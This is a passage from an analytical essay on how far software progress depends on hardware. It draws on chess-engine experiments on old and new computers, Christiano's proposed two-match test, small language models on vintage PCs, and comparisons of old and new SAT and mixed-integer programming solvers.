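The last figure is an estimate because the billion-parameter model does not fit in memory. The computer would have to keep reading it from disk, so each token would take almost two minutes. The 15-million-parameter model does fit and can write a short children's story in a few minutes. A user of the developer SupraLabs later ran a 50-million-parameter model at 1.3 tokens per second on a 26-year-old Athlon, though he found its answers somewhat silly.

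In *Llama-TinyStories*, vinothkumarn trained a similar small model on about a billion tokens. At 1.03 tokens per second, the Pentium II would need about 30 years to read that much text once, and more than 90 years to train on it, because training takes roughly three times as much calculation as reading. Better programming might make training several times faster, but it would still take decades. The Pentium II would also run out of memory. Karpathy's file for the 15-million-parameter model takes up 61 megabytes, and the usual training method stores about four numbers for every parameter instead of one, so training would need about 240 megabytes.

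The fastest supercomputer of 1998 could have trained a model of that size on a billion tokens in little more than a day at full speed, since the training takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The greater obstacle would have been the training text. The model learned from simple stories that much larger language models had written, so some of the compute behind it went into producing its data. A Pentium II could have run the finished model, but training it from the method alone would have required a supercomputer and a billion tokens of suitable text.

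### Tuning at modern speeds

Programmers adjust their programs on the machines they have. In chess programs much of this work concerns how far to follow each line of play, and the best setting depends on how many positions the program has time to examine. In February 2022 Stockfish's developers tested a set of changes that a volunteer had tuned over 150,000 games. The main effect was that the program looked further ahead along certain critical lines. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022) records the results:

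| Thinking time | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,194 | 1,398 | 2,376 |
| Very long | 1,326 | 1,127 | 1,947 |

That is about 14 Elo points worse in short games and 16 points better in very long ones. Both tests stopped once the result was clear, which tends to exaggerate effect sizes, but the change of sign matters more here. The developers accepted the change. In a comment in Stockfish's source code, they now warn that some values do not scale evenly with thinking time, and that they have optimised these values for games with at least three minutes per player.

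In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke explained that developers run most of their tests on very fast games, in which a modern computer still examines a few million positions per move. He thought "nobody optimizes" for fewer positions than that. He had to recompile Stockfish for older instruction sets, and guessed that running it without other changes might reduce performance by a factor of a few.

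This problem may be smaller for chess than one would expect from the difference in processor speeds. A Pentium from 1995 ran Hippke's version of Stockfish at about 6,200 positions per second. In three minutes it would search about a million positions, which is not very far below the range in which developers test. A 1989 computer would search 180,000 in the same time.

### Costs that pay off only at scale

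Some methods require extra work at the start, which saves time overall only if the problem is large enough. For example, repeatedly halving a list of a million names is a fast way to find one, but it works only if the list is in alphabetical order. Sorting the list takes about 20 million steps. Finding a name by reading through the unsorted list takes half a million on average, so sorting first saves time only if you need to look up more than about 40 names. On a computer too slow to do 40 lookups, reading through the unsorted list is the better method.

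Schröder thought most of the last few decades' progress in chess search was of this kind. He listed methods he did not have when he wrote the Mephisto's program, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, or checking whether a position is so good that the player could safely skip a turn. These methods save more work the deeper a program searches, and the Mephisto could not search very deep because it examined only 500 to 600 positions per second. He guessed that everything programmers have learned since would add about 100 Elo points on that machine. Uri Blass, another programmer in the thread, guessed at least 200, because a better formula for judging positions helps at any depth. Blass added that nobody would find out unless someone paid for the work.

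Either guess would be a real gain, but a small one compared with how much chess programs have improved on modern computers. The obstacle is the number of positions the machine can search per move, so rewriting the program for the old processor would not remove it. Of these examples, slow machines with shallow searches best support Shulman's remark, while the unwritten MMX code does not support it.

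### Christiano's two matches

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides the progress of chess programs into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Christiano proposed an experiment to separate these factors and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who carried it out convincingly. He most wanted to know the contribution of better software, because it indicates what a huge investment in software research might achieve.

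The experiment compares two programs from very different times, each among the best of its day on the typical hardware of that day. In the first match, the old program runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up.

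Christiano illustrates this with invented results. Suppose the new program wins the first match with 1 per cent of the old hardware, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The new software is then worth a factor of 100 in compute at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level.

If the new program needed a hundredth of the old program's calculation at every level of play, both matches would give 100. The first match measures how much the new ideas help on the task the old programmers were working on. The second measures that gain combined with any gain from the new program's ability to use a large computer well. Dividing 10,000 by 100 gives the gain from this adaptation, which is another factor of 100.

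The first match also resembles a software-only acceleration, because the software gets much better while the hardware stays fixed. The usual estimates of software progress fall between the two answers, depending on the hardware the researchers happened to use.

Most of Christiano's detailed instructions guard against the other causes of failure. The new program should get no more memory than the old machine had. The experimenter should use whichever modern program works best on tiny computers, even if a different one works best on large computers. Ideally, a team would still be improving that program for tiny computers, because otherwise the first match understates what people now know how to do.

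Knowledge produced on large computers biases the first match in the opposite direction. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more compute than the old programmers could have obtained. Otherwise, the match would attribute gains from modern computing power to human ingenuity.

That instruction is hard to apply to a neural network, which consists of learned rules of thumb. One commenter objected that most of the recent progress in game-playing programs comes from training large networks, so an experiment that leaves this out provides little evidence about AI. Christiano replied that the return on software research in one field is still evidence about others. If doubling the research effort doubles performance in several fields, a similar return becomes more likely for neural networks. Hippke later ran chess experiments along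 these lines.

### A gain that grows without new ideas

A simple model shows how the two matches can give such different results. Reducible error is the part of a program's error that more compute could remove. Suppose it falls as C^−a for the old method and as C^−b for the new one, where C is compute and b is greater than a, so the new method's error falls faster. The two curves cross at one amount of compute, C*, where both methods have the same error, E*.

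- With compute C, the old method's error is E* × (C/C*)^−a.
- With compute N, the new method's error is E* × (N/C*)^−b.
- The errors are equal when N = C* × (C/C*)^(a/b).

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method needs for the same result, or C divided by N. This gives f(C) = (C/C*)^(1−a/b). With a/b = 0.75 and C* = 10¹², which are illustrative numbers and not measurements of any real program, the results are:

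| Compute of the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 1,000 |

Below 10¹² operations, the new method performs worse than the old one. Someone with a computer limited to 10⁸ operations would need ten times as much compute to match the old method's results using the new method, and would be right to reject it. On Hooker's account, researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1980s were in roughly this position. They could not have learned from tests on their own machines that the method they rejected had the steeper curve, unless they tested both methods at several sizes and compared the slopes.

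The gain grows a hundredfold between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ operations without any new idea. Christiano's matches would detect this. Suppose the old hardware provides 10¹⁶ operations and the new hardware 10²¹. The new method wins the first match with a tenth of the old hardware. In the second, the old method needs 1,000 times the new hardware. The gains of 10 and 1,000 differ by a factor of 100 entirely because of the difference in slope.

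Now suppose that developers all use the new method and quadruple their compute every year, going from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ in about ten years. A researcher who compares their programs with the old method each year will see the gain rise from 10 to 1,000, or almost 60 per cent a year, and may well report this as the pace of algorithmic progress. If the developers stopped increasing their compute, this apparent progress would stop at once, though they would keep the gain they had already reached.

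If a and b are equal, the curves never cross and the gain is the same at every scale. Both matches then give the same result, and a new program is as valuable on an old computer as on a new one. Which case applies to language models depends on their exponents, and the main source of those measurements is the set of comparisons by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues.

Real programs do not always follow such smooth curves. A network that is slightly too big for the memory slows down abruptly, as in EXO Labs' estimate for the billion-parameter model. If the old method stops improving, as Kosoy expected of support vector machines, the second match has no finite answer.

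## Chess programs on old and new computers

Hippke had finished half of Christiano's experiment before Christiano proposed it. He started from the 1997 match in which the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850. Deep Blue combined 30 processors with 480 special-purpose chess chips, but its program was simple by today's standards. Hippke wanted to know how small a computer could have played at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

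### Slowing Stockfish down

For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that judges positions with a hand-written formula. He limited the number of positions it could examine in a game instead of running it on old machines. A program that examines only a thousandth as many positions should play about as well as it would on a computer a thousand times slower. He simulated 10,000 matches in which slowed-down copies played each other and a series of older programs, to get a rating for each amount of search. He then used old benchmarks to convert the amounts of search into MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a traditional measure of processor speed), and MIPS into calendar years.

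At the speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell below 3000 when Hippke cut the speed from about 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand, and below Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which came out in 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. By these figures, an ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that the hardware overhang in chess was slightly more than ten years at its peak, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

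The advantage of newer software over programs of the time shrank on computers with a 386, the processor generation before the 486. Hippke thought this was because no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine. He expected later programs to run into the same limit, and guessed that the overhang would stay below three orders of magnitude.

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger neural network than Stockfish ever has. Leela needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of 3000, about twice the compute Stockfish 8 needed. As compute increased, Leela's rating rose slightly faster than Stockfish's. This is an example of a method that does worse on small machines but improves faster with more compute, though Hippke ran Leela without the graphics processors it was built for.

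### The 2021 rerun

Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time with enough detail for others to reproduce it. He started from a public rating list that rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That allows 22.5 seconds per move, and at 777,000 positions per second the program examines about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then had this version play a copy with half its time, had that copy play another with half its own time, and continued for twelve halvings.

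| Thousand positions per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

Chess programmers often say that doubling the compute adds about 70 Elo points. In Hippke's results it adds 14 at the top of the table and 335 at the bottom. The individual steps are noisy, even though he played 1,000 games for each of the lower ones, but the gain clearly shrinks as compute grows. How quickly it shrinks depends on the program. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a rival program from 2013, the gain dropped below 70 points per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish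 8.

In 2021, Hippke changed his estimate of when a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The chess results were almost the same as in 2020, with ratings that differed by less than 50 points at every halving, but he converted them into years differently. The earlier conversion used MIPS, which overstates the chess performance of old processors because modern chips examine more positions per instruction. A 150 MHz Pentium examines about 20 positions per second for each MIPS, and an AMD Ryzen about 47. Hippke therefore switched to measured Stockfish speeds and compared processors that cost less than $1,000 in their day. He still found an overhang of about ten years, because the PC programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006.

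The date also depends on how long the computer may think, and Hippke's numbers allow an earlier one. Any year derived from his table is therefore much less certain than the table itself. By interpolation, Stockfish 8 needs a little over 80,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850. At 22.5 seconds per move, that requires 3,700 positions per second, and Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200. At three minutes per move, the usual pace of a championship game, it requires about 460 positions per second, and he lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000.

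The speeds for the two oldest machines are real measurements, but apparently of a different version of Stockfish. They match the speeds that the user hammerklavier got with Stockfish 6 and posted in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a 2017 TalkChess thread. He had tried for more than two years to compile Stockfish for such processors, and only version 6 worked. Another user explained that later versions require a newer dialect of the programming language, which old compilers don't support.

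### Old programs on new computers

For a complete swap test, Hippke planned to rate a 1997 program and a 2021 program on PCs from both years. He still lacked a rating for the old program on the new computer, which he took up in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, but its versions from the 1990s cannot communicate with modern testing software. He settled on Rebel 6, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to the modern communication standard. The Rebel family was among the strongest chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s.

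Rebel played 1,000 games against Stockfish 14 on a modern machine and lost all of them. This shows that Stockfish is much stronger but doesn't measure the gap. The rating lists put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind should get about three draws in 1,000 games, so a result of zero is compatible with a gap of that size or larger. Hippke could have reduced Stockfish's time until the games became closer, but he had already done that experiment. To learn how much compute Rebel needs to match Stockfish, someone would have to give Rebel perhaps thousands of times more time, and each game would then take days.

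Hippke instead compared two versions of Stockfish released closer together, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, Stockfish's speed on a good desktop processor rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second.

Better software had the same effect as 32 times the compute, or five doublings, while better hardware supplied 8 times the compute, or three doublings. If these gains add up, software accounts for five eighths of the progress, or 63 per cent. Hippke calculated the split in Elo points and attributed 50 to 70 per cent to software. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with 8 times the compute. That is half of the 379 points that separate the two versions on a rating list with many different programs, and 30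 per cent of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions of Stockfish against each other.

Hippke's percentages slightly understate software's share of the progress. The 379 points are the gap between the two programs on equal hardware, so they include no hardware progress. Moving the 2013 program from the 2013 computer to the new one adds 189 points, and switching to the new program adds another 379, so software accounts for two thirds of the total gain. The measurements are also not perfectly consistent. If five doublings close the gap, three should close at least 60 per cent of it, because each doubling adds less than the one before, but Hippke measured 50 per cent at most. A discrepancy of that size is not surprising with matches of about 100 games.

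*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes more of the progress to hardware. It finds that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But hardware and software improved together over those years, so historical results alone cannot show how well the 2013 program would have played on the 2021 computer.

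### The 1995 championship

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared the contributions of software and hardware to progress in computer chess. He used Stockfish 8 and Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. He avoided versions with a neural network to exclude the compute used in development. An entrant with modern software could have won that championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, while one with modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Christiano wrote that, by this measure, software progress looks several times less important than hardware progress.

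He added that the ranking reverses if one asks how programs reached their 2015 strength. Software then looks far more important than hardware, because old programs basically cannot play that well on any amount of hardware.

Both statements follow from the diminishing returns in Hippke's table. Suppose a new program is 200 points stronger than an old one on any computer, and the old program gains as much from each doubling of compute as Stockfish 8 does. At 8,500 positions per move, the old program can make up the 200 points with one doubling. At 546,000, it needs five doublings, or 32 times the compute. Above 17 million, where a doubling adds less than 14 points, it would need more than 14 doublings, or over 16,000 times the compute. The same 200-point software improvement therefore replaces a larger multiple of compute on faster computers.

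One reply to Christiano proposed a formula guessed from the graph. Leaving out constants, a program's rating is log(log C) + t, where C is compute and t is the date, which stands for software progress. If compute grows exponentially, log C is proportional to t, so with suitable units the rating becomes log t + t and rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and shrinks over time, while the second comes from software and stays constant. On this formula, hardware dominated the early history of computer chess and software dominates later, so no single percentage describes the split between them over the whole period.

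The formula has another consequence. If better software adds s to the rating, the old program matches the new one when log(log C_old) = log(log C_new) + s. This means that C_old = C_new^k, where k = e^s. Take k = 1.2 as an illustration:

| Compute of the new program | Compute the old program needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |

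The compute-equivalent gain grows a hundredfold, and Christiano's method would count that growth as software adapting to bigger computers. Yet in this formula the new software adds the same number of points on every computer. A small compute-equivalent gain on old machines is therefore weak evidence that programmers were fitting their software to new ones. The gain may be small only because hardware was still so effective at that level of play that a little more of it helped as much as better software.

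A factor of 50 is also much more than some programmers expected. In *Hardware vs Software*, a TalkChess thread from 2008, a programmer called Don bet that someone who travelled back in time with everything known about chess programming in 2008 could not write a significantly better program for the old machines. Don expected the traveller to gain no more than one could get "by waiting a couple of years for computers to double in speed". A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take about a decade.

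Don might still win a stricter version of the bet, in which the traveller brings only ideas and has to write and test the program on the computers of the time. His opponent, Uri Blass, thought that better search and better judgement of positions would help on any machine. He cited matches in which Rybka 3, then the leading program, ran on one 1.2 GHz core and played about evenly against two strong rivals running on four 2.4 GHz cores, with scores of 20–19 and 20–20.

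### Tests with newer versions

The Stockfish project has since measured how a gain of this kind changes with thinking time. According to *Useful data*, a page of the project's test results, Stockfish 14 from 2021 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 from 2024 in games of ten seconds per player, and about 16 times as much in games of one minute. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the testers went only up to 8 times. Stockfish 14 was still losing at that point, however, so the new version's compute-equivalent gain clearly grew with thinking time.

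Measured in Elo points, however, Stockfish 17's advantage was smaller in longer games. With one of the two sets of openings, it was 108 points ahead in the short games and 72 in the longer ones. Other ratings follow the same pattern. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 11 by 395 points in its shortest games and by 225 in its longest. The same games can therefore make software progress appear to help most when there is little compute, if it is measured in rating points, or when there is a lot, if it is measured in compute.

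Part of the growth comes from the search methods that Schröder described, which save more work the deeper a program searches. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to search 20 half-moves deep, about 21 times as many for 30, and 338 times as many for 49. These ratios don't measure gains in playing strength. Blass pointed out in 2008 that a program that skips more moves plays worse at the same depth, so comparing programs by depth makes newer ones look stronger than they are.

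Other tests have matched a slowed-down Stockfish against strong older programs. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost, 2020), Roman Zhukov reported a match against Fruit 2.1, which Blass called the leading single-processor program of 2005. Fruit had over two hours per game on a modern processor and examined about 275 million positions per move. Stockfish, in an April 2020 version without a neural network, had eight seconds per game and 8 megabytes for its table of positions. It examined 187,000 positions per move, nearly 1,500 times fewer than Fruit, and won by 70.5 to 29.5.

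Zhukov chose that number because it corresponds to 1,000 positions per second at three minutes per move. Hammerklavier measured 1,000 positions per second on the 386 with Stockfish 6. If the 2020 version could run at a similar speed on the 386, a 1989 computer would have beaten the best software of 2005 running on a processor more than twenty years newer than the 386.

Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes an even more lopsided test. EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. It examined 2,200 positions per second and easily beat a version of Fritz that had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. EvilNalu then matched it against Stockfish 1.0, which he rated at 2850 and which examined 1.8 million positions per second on a fast desktop processor.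 To make these games closer, he slowed the Raspberry Pi down and gave it a thirtieth of its opponent's time. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100 with the equivalent of 50 positions per second, and 59.5 with the equivalent of 100 positions per second.

The two programs therefore play about equally well when the new one examines between 18,000 and 36,000 times fewer positions. The saving in compute is smaller, because the newer program does more work on each position. EvilNalu found that Stockfish 17.1 examines about a third as many positions per second as Stockfish 6. Even if the newer program used ten times as much compute per position as Stockfish 1.0, it would still need well over 1,000 times less compute overall.

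In 2026 Agron Kovaci gave Stockfish 18 only nine seconds per game against 15 minutes for Houdini 6, a top program from before the switch to neural networks. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reports that Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5. Houdini did better against a field of 20 modern programs with the same handicap, scoring 50.6 per cent after 400 games. Another programmer objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal copy of Stockfish. If so, the match is closer to a comparison of two generations of Stockfish, which makes it more useful for this purpose.

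The gains in these tests are far larger than Christiano's 50, but they don't contradict him. He asked what modern software was worth at the level of 1995, where the old program ran on the hardware it was written for. Zhukov and EvilNalu ran old programs on newer and faster processors than the original programmers had, and all three testers gave the old program far more time than its opponent. With that much compute, extra time improves play less and less.

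### How much the flaws matter

Christiano worried that Hippke had reduced the amount of search without reducing the memory. *Useful data* provides figures for estimating the error. With a table of 1 megabyte instead of 64, Stockfish 15.1 lost 48 points in one-minute games. With 1 megabyte instead of 256, it lost 95 points in four-minute games. Around Kasparov's level, Stockfish 8 loses about 130 points each time its compute is halved, so a memory shortage that severe would have less effect than halving the compute. The real effect is probably smaller, since a slow computer examines fewer positions and takes longer to fill the table. Hammerklavier used a 4-megabyte table on his 386 and a 16-megabyte table on his 486. That was more than most owners had. A contributor to the same thread recalled that a typical 486 came with only 4 to 8 megabytes of memory in total.

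The ratings are the other big uncertainty. Hippke built the 2021 table only from games between copies of Stockfish 8, and games within one family exaggerate differences. The gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, for example, is 631 points in such games rather than 379. If the table exaggerates in the same proportion, the drop from 3302 to 2850 should be only about 270 points. The slow machine would then play at about 3030, and the overhang would be larger than Hippke thought.

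Zhukov's match suggests an error in the other direction. He rated Fruit at a little over 2800, which puts Stockfish at 2950 or slightly higher. Hippke's table gives an older, weaker Stockfish about 3000 for the same amount of search. Crafty's developer warned in the 2008 thread that comparing ratings from separate groups of players is meaningless, and Kasparov earned his rating against humans. Still, an error of 200 points would change the compute needed by only a factor of about three, which is small compared with two or three orders of magnitude.

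Two of the flaws make new software look worse than it is. First, Hippke left out the gain from rewriting Stockfish for an old chip, which is perhaps severalfold. Second, he tested Stockfish 3 against 13 only in games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that the result would hold for longer games. The results for versions 14 and 17 suggest that in longer games the old version would need even more than 32 times the compute.

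Modern programs were developed with the help of modern computers, and this advantage is harder to correct for. It affects the comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 most directly, because version 13 contains a trained neural network. Stockfish 8 has none, but its developers chose its rules and numbers by playing a huge number of test games. Suppose they test one change with 10,000 games on a computer that searches a million positions per second, giving each player ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Each game would require searching about 30 million positions, and the whole test 300 billion, which would take the 1995 Pentium a year and a half.

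One contributor to *The future of computer chess* argued that anyone could now beat the old programs on the old machines by taking the best program of the time and using a modern computer to optimise its settings. Nobody seems to have tried this. The optimised program would contain no new ideas, so its advantage would measure how much of the factor of 50 comes from testing.

### Does new chess software fail on old computers?

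Shulman wrote that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware, and Steiner asked him for examples. Steiner said that modern Stockfish beats historical chess programs even with the same resources, except on computers so old that they have too little memory to load it.

The tests support Steiner. On the available evidence, Stockfish without a neural network would beat the programs of the time by a wide margin on any PC from the 386 onwards. Shulman's remark is true of chess only in a weaker sense. New software gives the same gain as perhaps 50 times more hardware on an old machine, compared with thousands of times more on a new one. Much of that difference may come from diminishing returns rather than from programmers fitting their work to larger computers.

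Some old computers have too little memory for the newest versions of Stockfish. EvilNalu thought that a 286, the generation before the 386, might manage 100 positions per second with Stockfish 17.1, enough for a rating of about 2900, but that the neural network would be far too large for its memory. This may be a limit of Stockfish's network more than of neural networks in general. In 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, and Google held a contest that limited chess programs to 64 kilobytes in size and 5 megabytes of memory. A commenter in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024) called it an illusion that anything but a hand-written formula could win. But programmers have since mentioned a neural-network program that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes, and Folkert van Heusden "could barely fit" one of his own into 320 kilobytes of memory.

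The 8-bit chess computers are the best remaining case for Shulman. Schröder based his guess of only about 100 extra points for his Mephisto on its speed of 500 to 600 positions per second. At three minutes per move, that is about 100,000 positions, with which Stockfish 8 plays at about 2900 according to Hippke's table. The Mephisto was rated 1950. The two ratings come from different lists, but that is not enough to explain a gap of 950 points. So the small number of positions is not enough to explain Schröder's pessimism. The obstacle would be getting Stockfish to examine positions that fast on a 5 MHz chip that has no multiply instruction, with 8 kilobytes of memory. According to Hippke's table, Stockfish would match the Mephisto's rating at about 4,300 positions per move, or 24 per second. A port of Stockfish that ran faster than that should beat the Mephisto, if the lack of memory didn't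 weaken it too much.

Whittington would probably not count such a win as software progress. He expected Stockfish to win even the 64-kilobyte match he had proposed, but in *The future of computer chess* he insisted that most of the progress was "hardware enabled". The poster syzygy took the opposite side and called the software progress spectacular, but agreed that hardware had enabled it, through the internet and by making it possible to test every change in many fast games. They disagree more about whether anyone could have written Stockfish on an old computer than about what it could do on one.

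## Logic solvers, optimisation and other fields

Chess programmers have worked on the same game for about seventy years, and their rating lists go back decades. Few other fields have such a record, so chess may be a poor guide to them. Logic solvers and planning software come closest, because some versions from around 2000 still run.

### Old and new logic solvers

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions such as "A or not B" and either finds true and false values for the variables that meet every condition or proves that no such values exist. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try them all. Early solvers guessed one value at a time, worked out what followed, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning. After each contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and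 adds a condition that rules out that combination, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

A year before Christiano proposed his chess experiment, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a full swap test on SAT solvers. Their old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and their new one a 2.6 GHz Xeon from 2019. They took 200 problems from a public benchmark set and gave each solver 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The solvers finished the following numbers of problems:

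| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers averaged 94 solved problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Together, the solvers in each group solved 124 different problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms have been at least as important for SAT as better hardware.

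The tie at 124 also gives a rough compute-equivalent gain, because it means that the new solvers helped as much as the faster computer did. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured a speed difference of about 20 times between a similar pair of processors. Two decades of progress in SAT software was therefore equivalent to roughly 20 times more compute on the 1999 machine, somewhat less than Christiano's figure of 50 for chess.

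The old solvers could do 87 problems on the old computer. New hardware adds 37, new software adds 37, and the two together add 111, so a third of the gain appears only when both change. That third could come from software adaptation or from the choice of problems. Suppose the new solvers were exactly 20 times as fast as the old ones on every problem and every machine. The counts would be the same if 37 of the problems took the old solvers between 15 minutes and 5 hours on the old computer, and another 74 took between 5 and 100 hours. Fichte and colleagues chose this benchmark set partly because modern solvers could finish most of it. They rejected older sets as too easy, and left out recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer.

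However, a constant speed-up can't explain why the rankings change. The three new solvers finish in opposite orders on the two computers. MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new computer but 29 fewer than Glucose on the old one. Grasp solved almost twice as many as siege on the old computer but fewer than siege on the new one. Within each group, the later solvers did worse than the earlier ones on the 1999 computer. That is good evidence for Shulman's remark, although even MapleSat solved slightly more problems on that computer than any single old solver.

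Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for MapleSat's result, but they suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its heavy tuning for modern hardware. Reprogramming might fix some of this, but they did not want to ask developers to try it, because solvers optimised for old machines would give a distorted picture. Christiano had hoped for this kind of optimisation in chess.

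Tuning is only part of the explanation. Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers of several generations that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. Knuth's plain backtracking solver finished 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so differences of one or two problems are not meaningful. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, it finished 4 on the old computer and 45 on the new one. Preprocessing takes time at the start that only the faster machine could recover. Knuth's clause-learning solver finished 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one, so clause learning also added many more solved problems on the faster machine.

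### Planning problems that old solvers never finish

Linear programming finds the best values for many quantities at once, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited materials. The total being optimised and every limit must be expressed as weighted sums of those quantities. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of flights an airline schedules. A solver first ignores that requirement. If the answer is 2.5 flights, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 flights and another with at least 3, then repeats the process in each. It drops a branch when the best possible result there is worse than a whole-number solution it has already found. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so programmers have put much of their effort into reducing it.

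Koch and colleagues measured hardware and software progress separately. To isolate hardware, they ran the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a recent 3.6 GHz desktop processor. Koch and colleagues report that a set of 16 network problems took 1,146 seconds on average on the old computer and 56 on the new one, a factor of 20. For software, they ran solvers from 2000–2003 and from 2017–2020 on the new computer and took the fastest result of each generation on each problem. The results for problems that both generations could solve within a day were:

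| Type of problem | Solved by both generations | Speed-up from software | Speed-up from hardware | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56 of 60 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer | 105 of 339 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, software supplies 42 per cent of the progress on linear problems and 57 per cent on mixed-integer ones.

These speed-ups leave out the problems on which software improved most. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in a 2017 benchmark set within a day, even on the new computer. The new solvers finished these in 104 seconds on average. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of 830, but Koch and colleagues declined to call this a speed-up because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. They showed that the average factor can range from 37 to more than 8,000, depending on the time limit and the penalty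 for unsolved problems.

Giving the old solvers more hardware would probably not have helped much. They solved only 14 more problems in 24 hours than in 2, with twelve times as much computing. This is what we would expect from Kosoy's objection to Xu. For many of the 149 problems, the old solvers may not match the new ones with any realistic amount of compute.

The comparison cannot detect adaptation because it lacks results for new solvers on the old computer. Modern solvers are 64-bit programs and will not run on a Pentium III. The factor of 50 is not a good substitute for Christiano's first match either. A problem that takes the old solvers a day on the new computer would have taken them almost three weeks on the old one, so the average includes problems that few people would have attempted in 2001.

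An earlier comparison of two versions of the solver CPLEX, which Koch and colleagues summarise, suggests a scale-dependent improvement, with larger gains on harder problems. The 2002 version was about 12 times as fast as the 1997 version overall, but 528 times as fast on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Some of this difference may be luck, because merely listing the same conditions in a different order can change solving times a lot. The problems on which the old version was slow will include many on which it was unlucky, and a new version would look better on those even without any improvement.

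There is also evidence that software has not simply followed hardware. The old solvers could solve 2 of the 339 mixed-integer problems without branching, and the new ones could solve 25. Over the same period, processor makers mainly added cores, which help solvers explore many branches in parallel. If programmers had mainly been fitting their solvers to new processors, they would have had more reason to look for methods that use many branches. Koch and colleagues remark that hardware and algorithms now work together less well than they used to.

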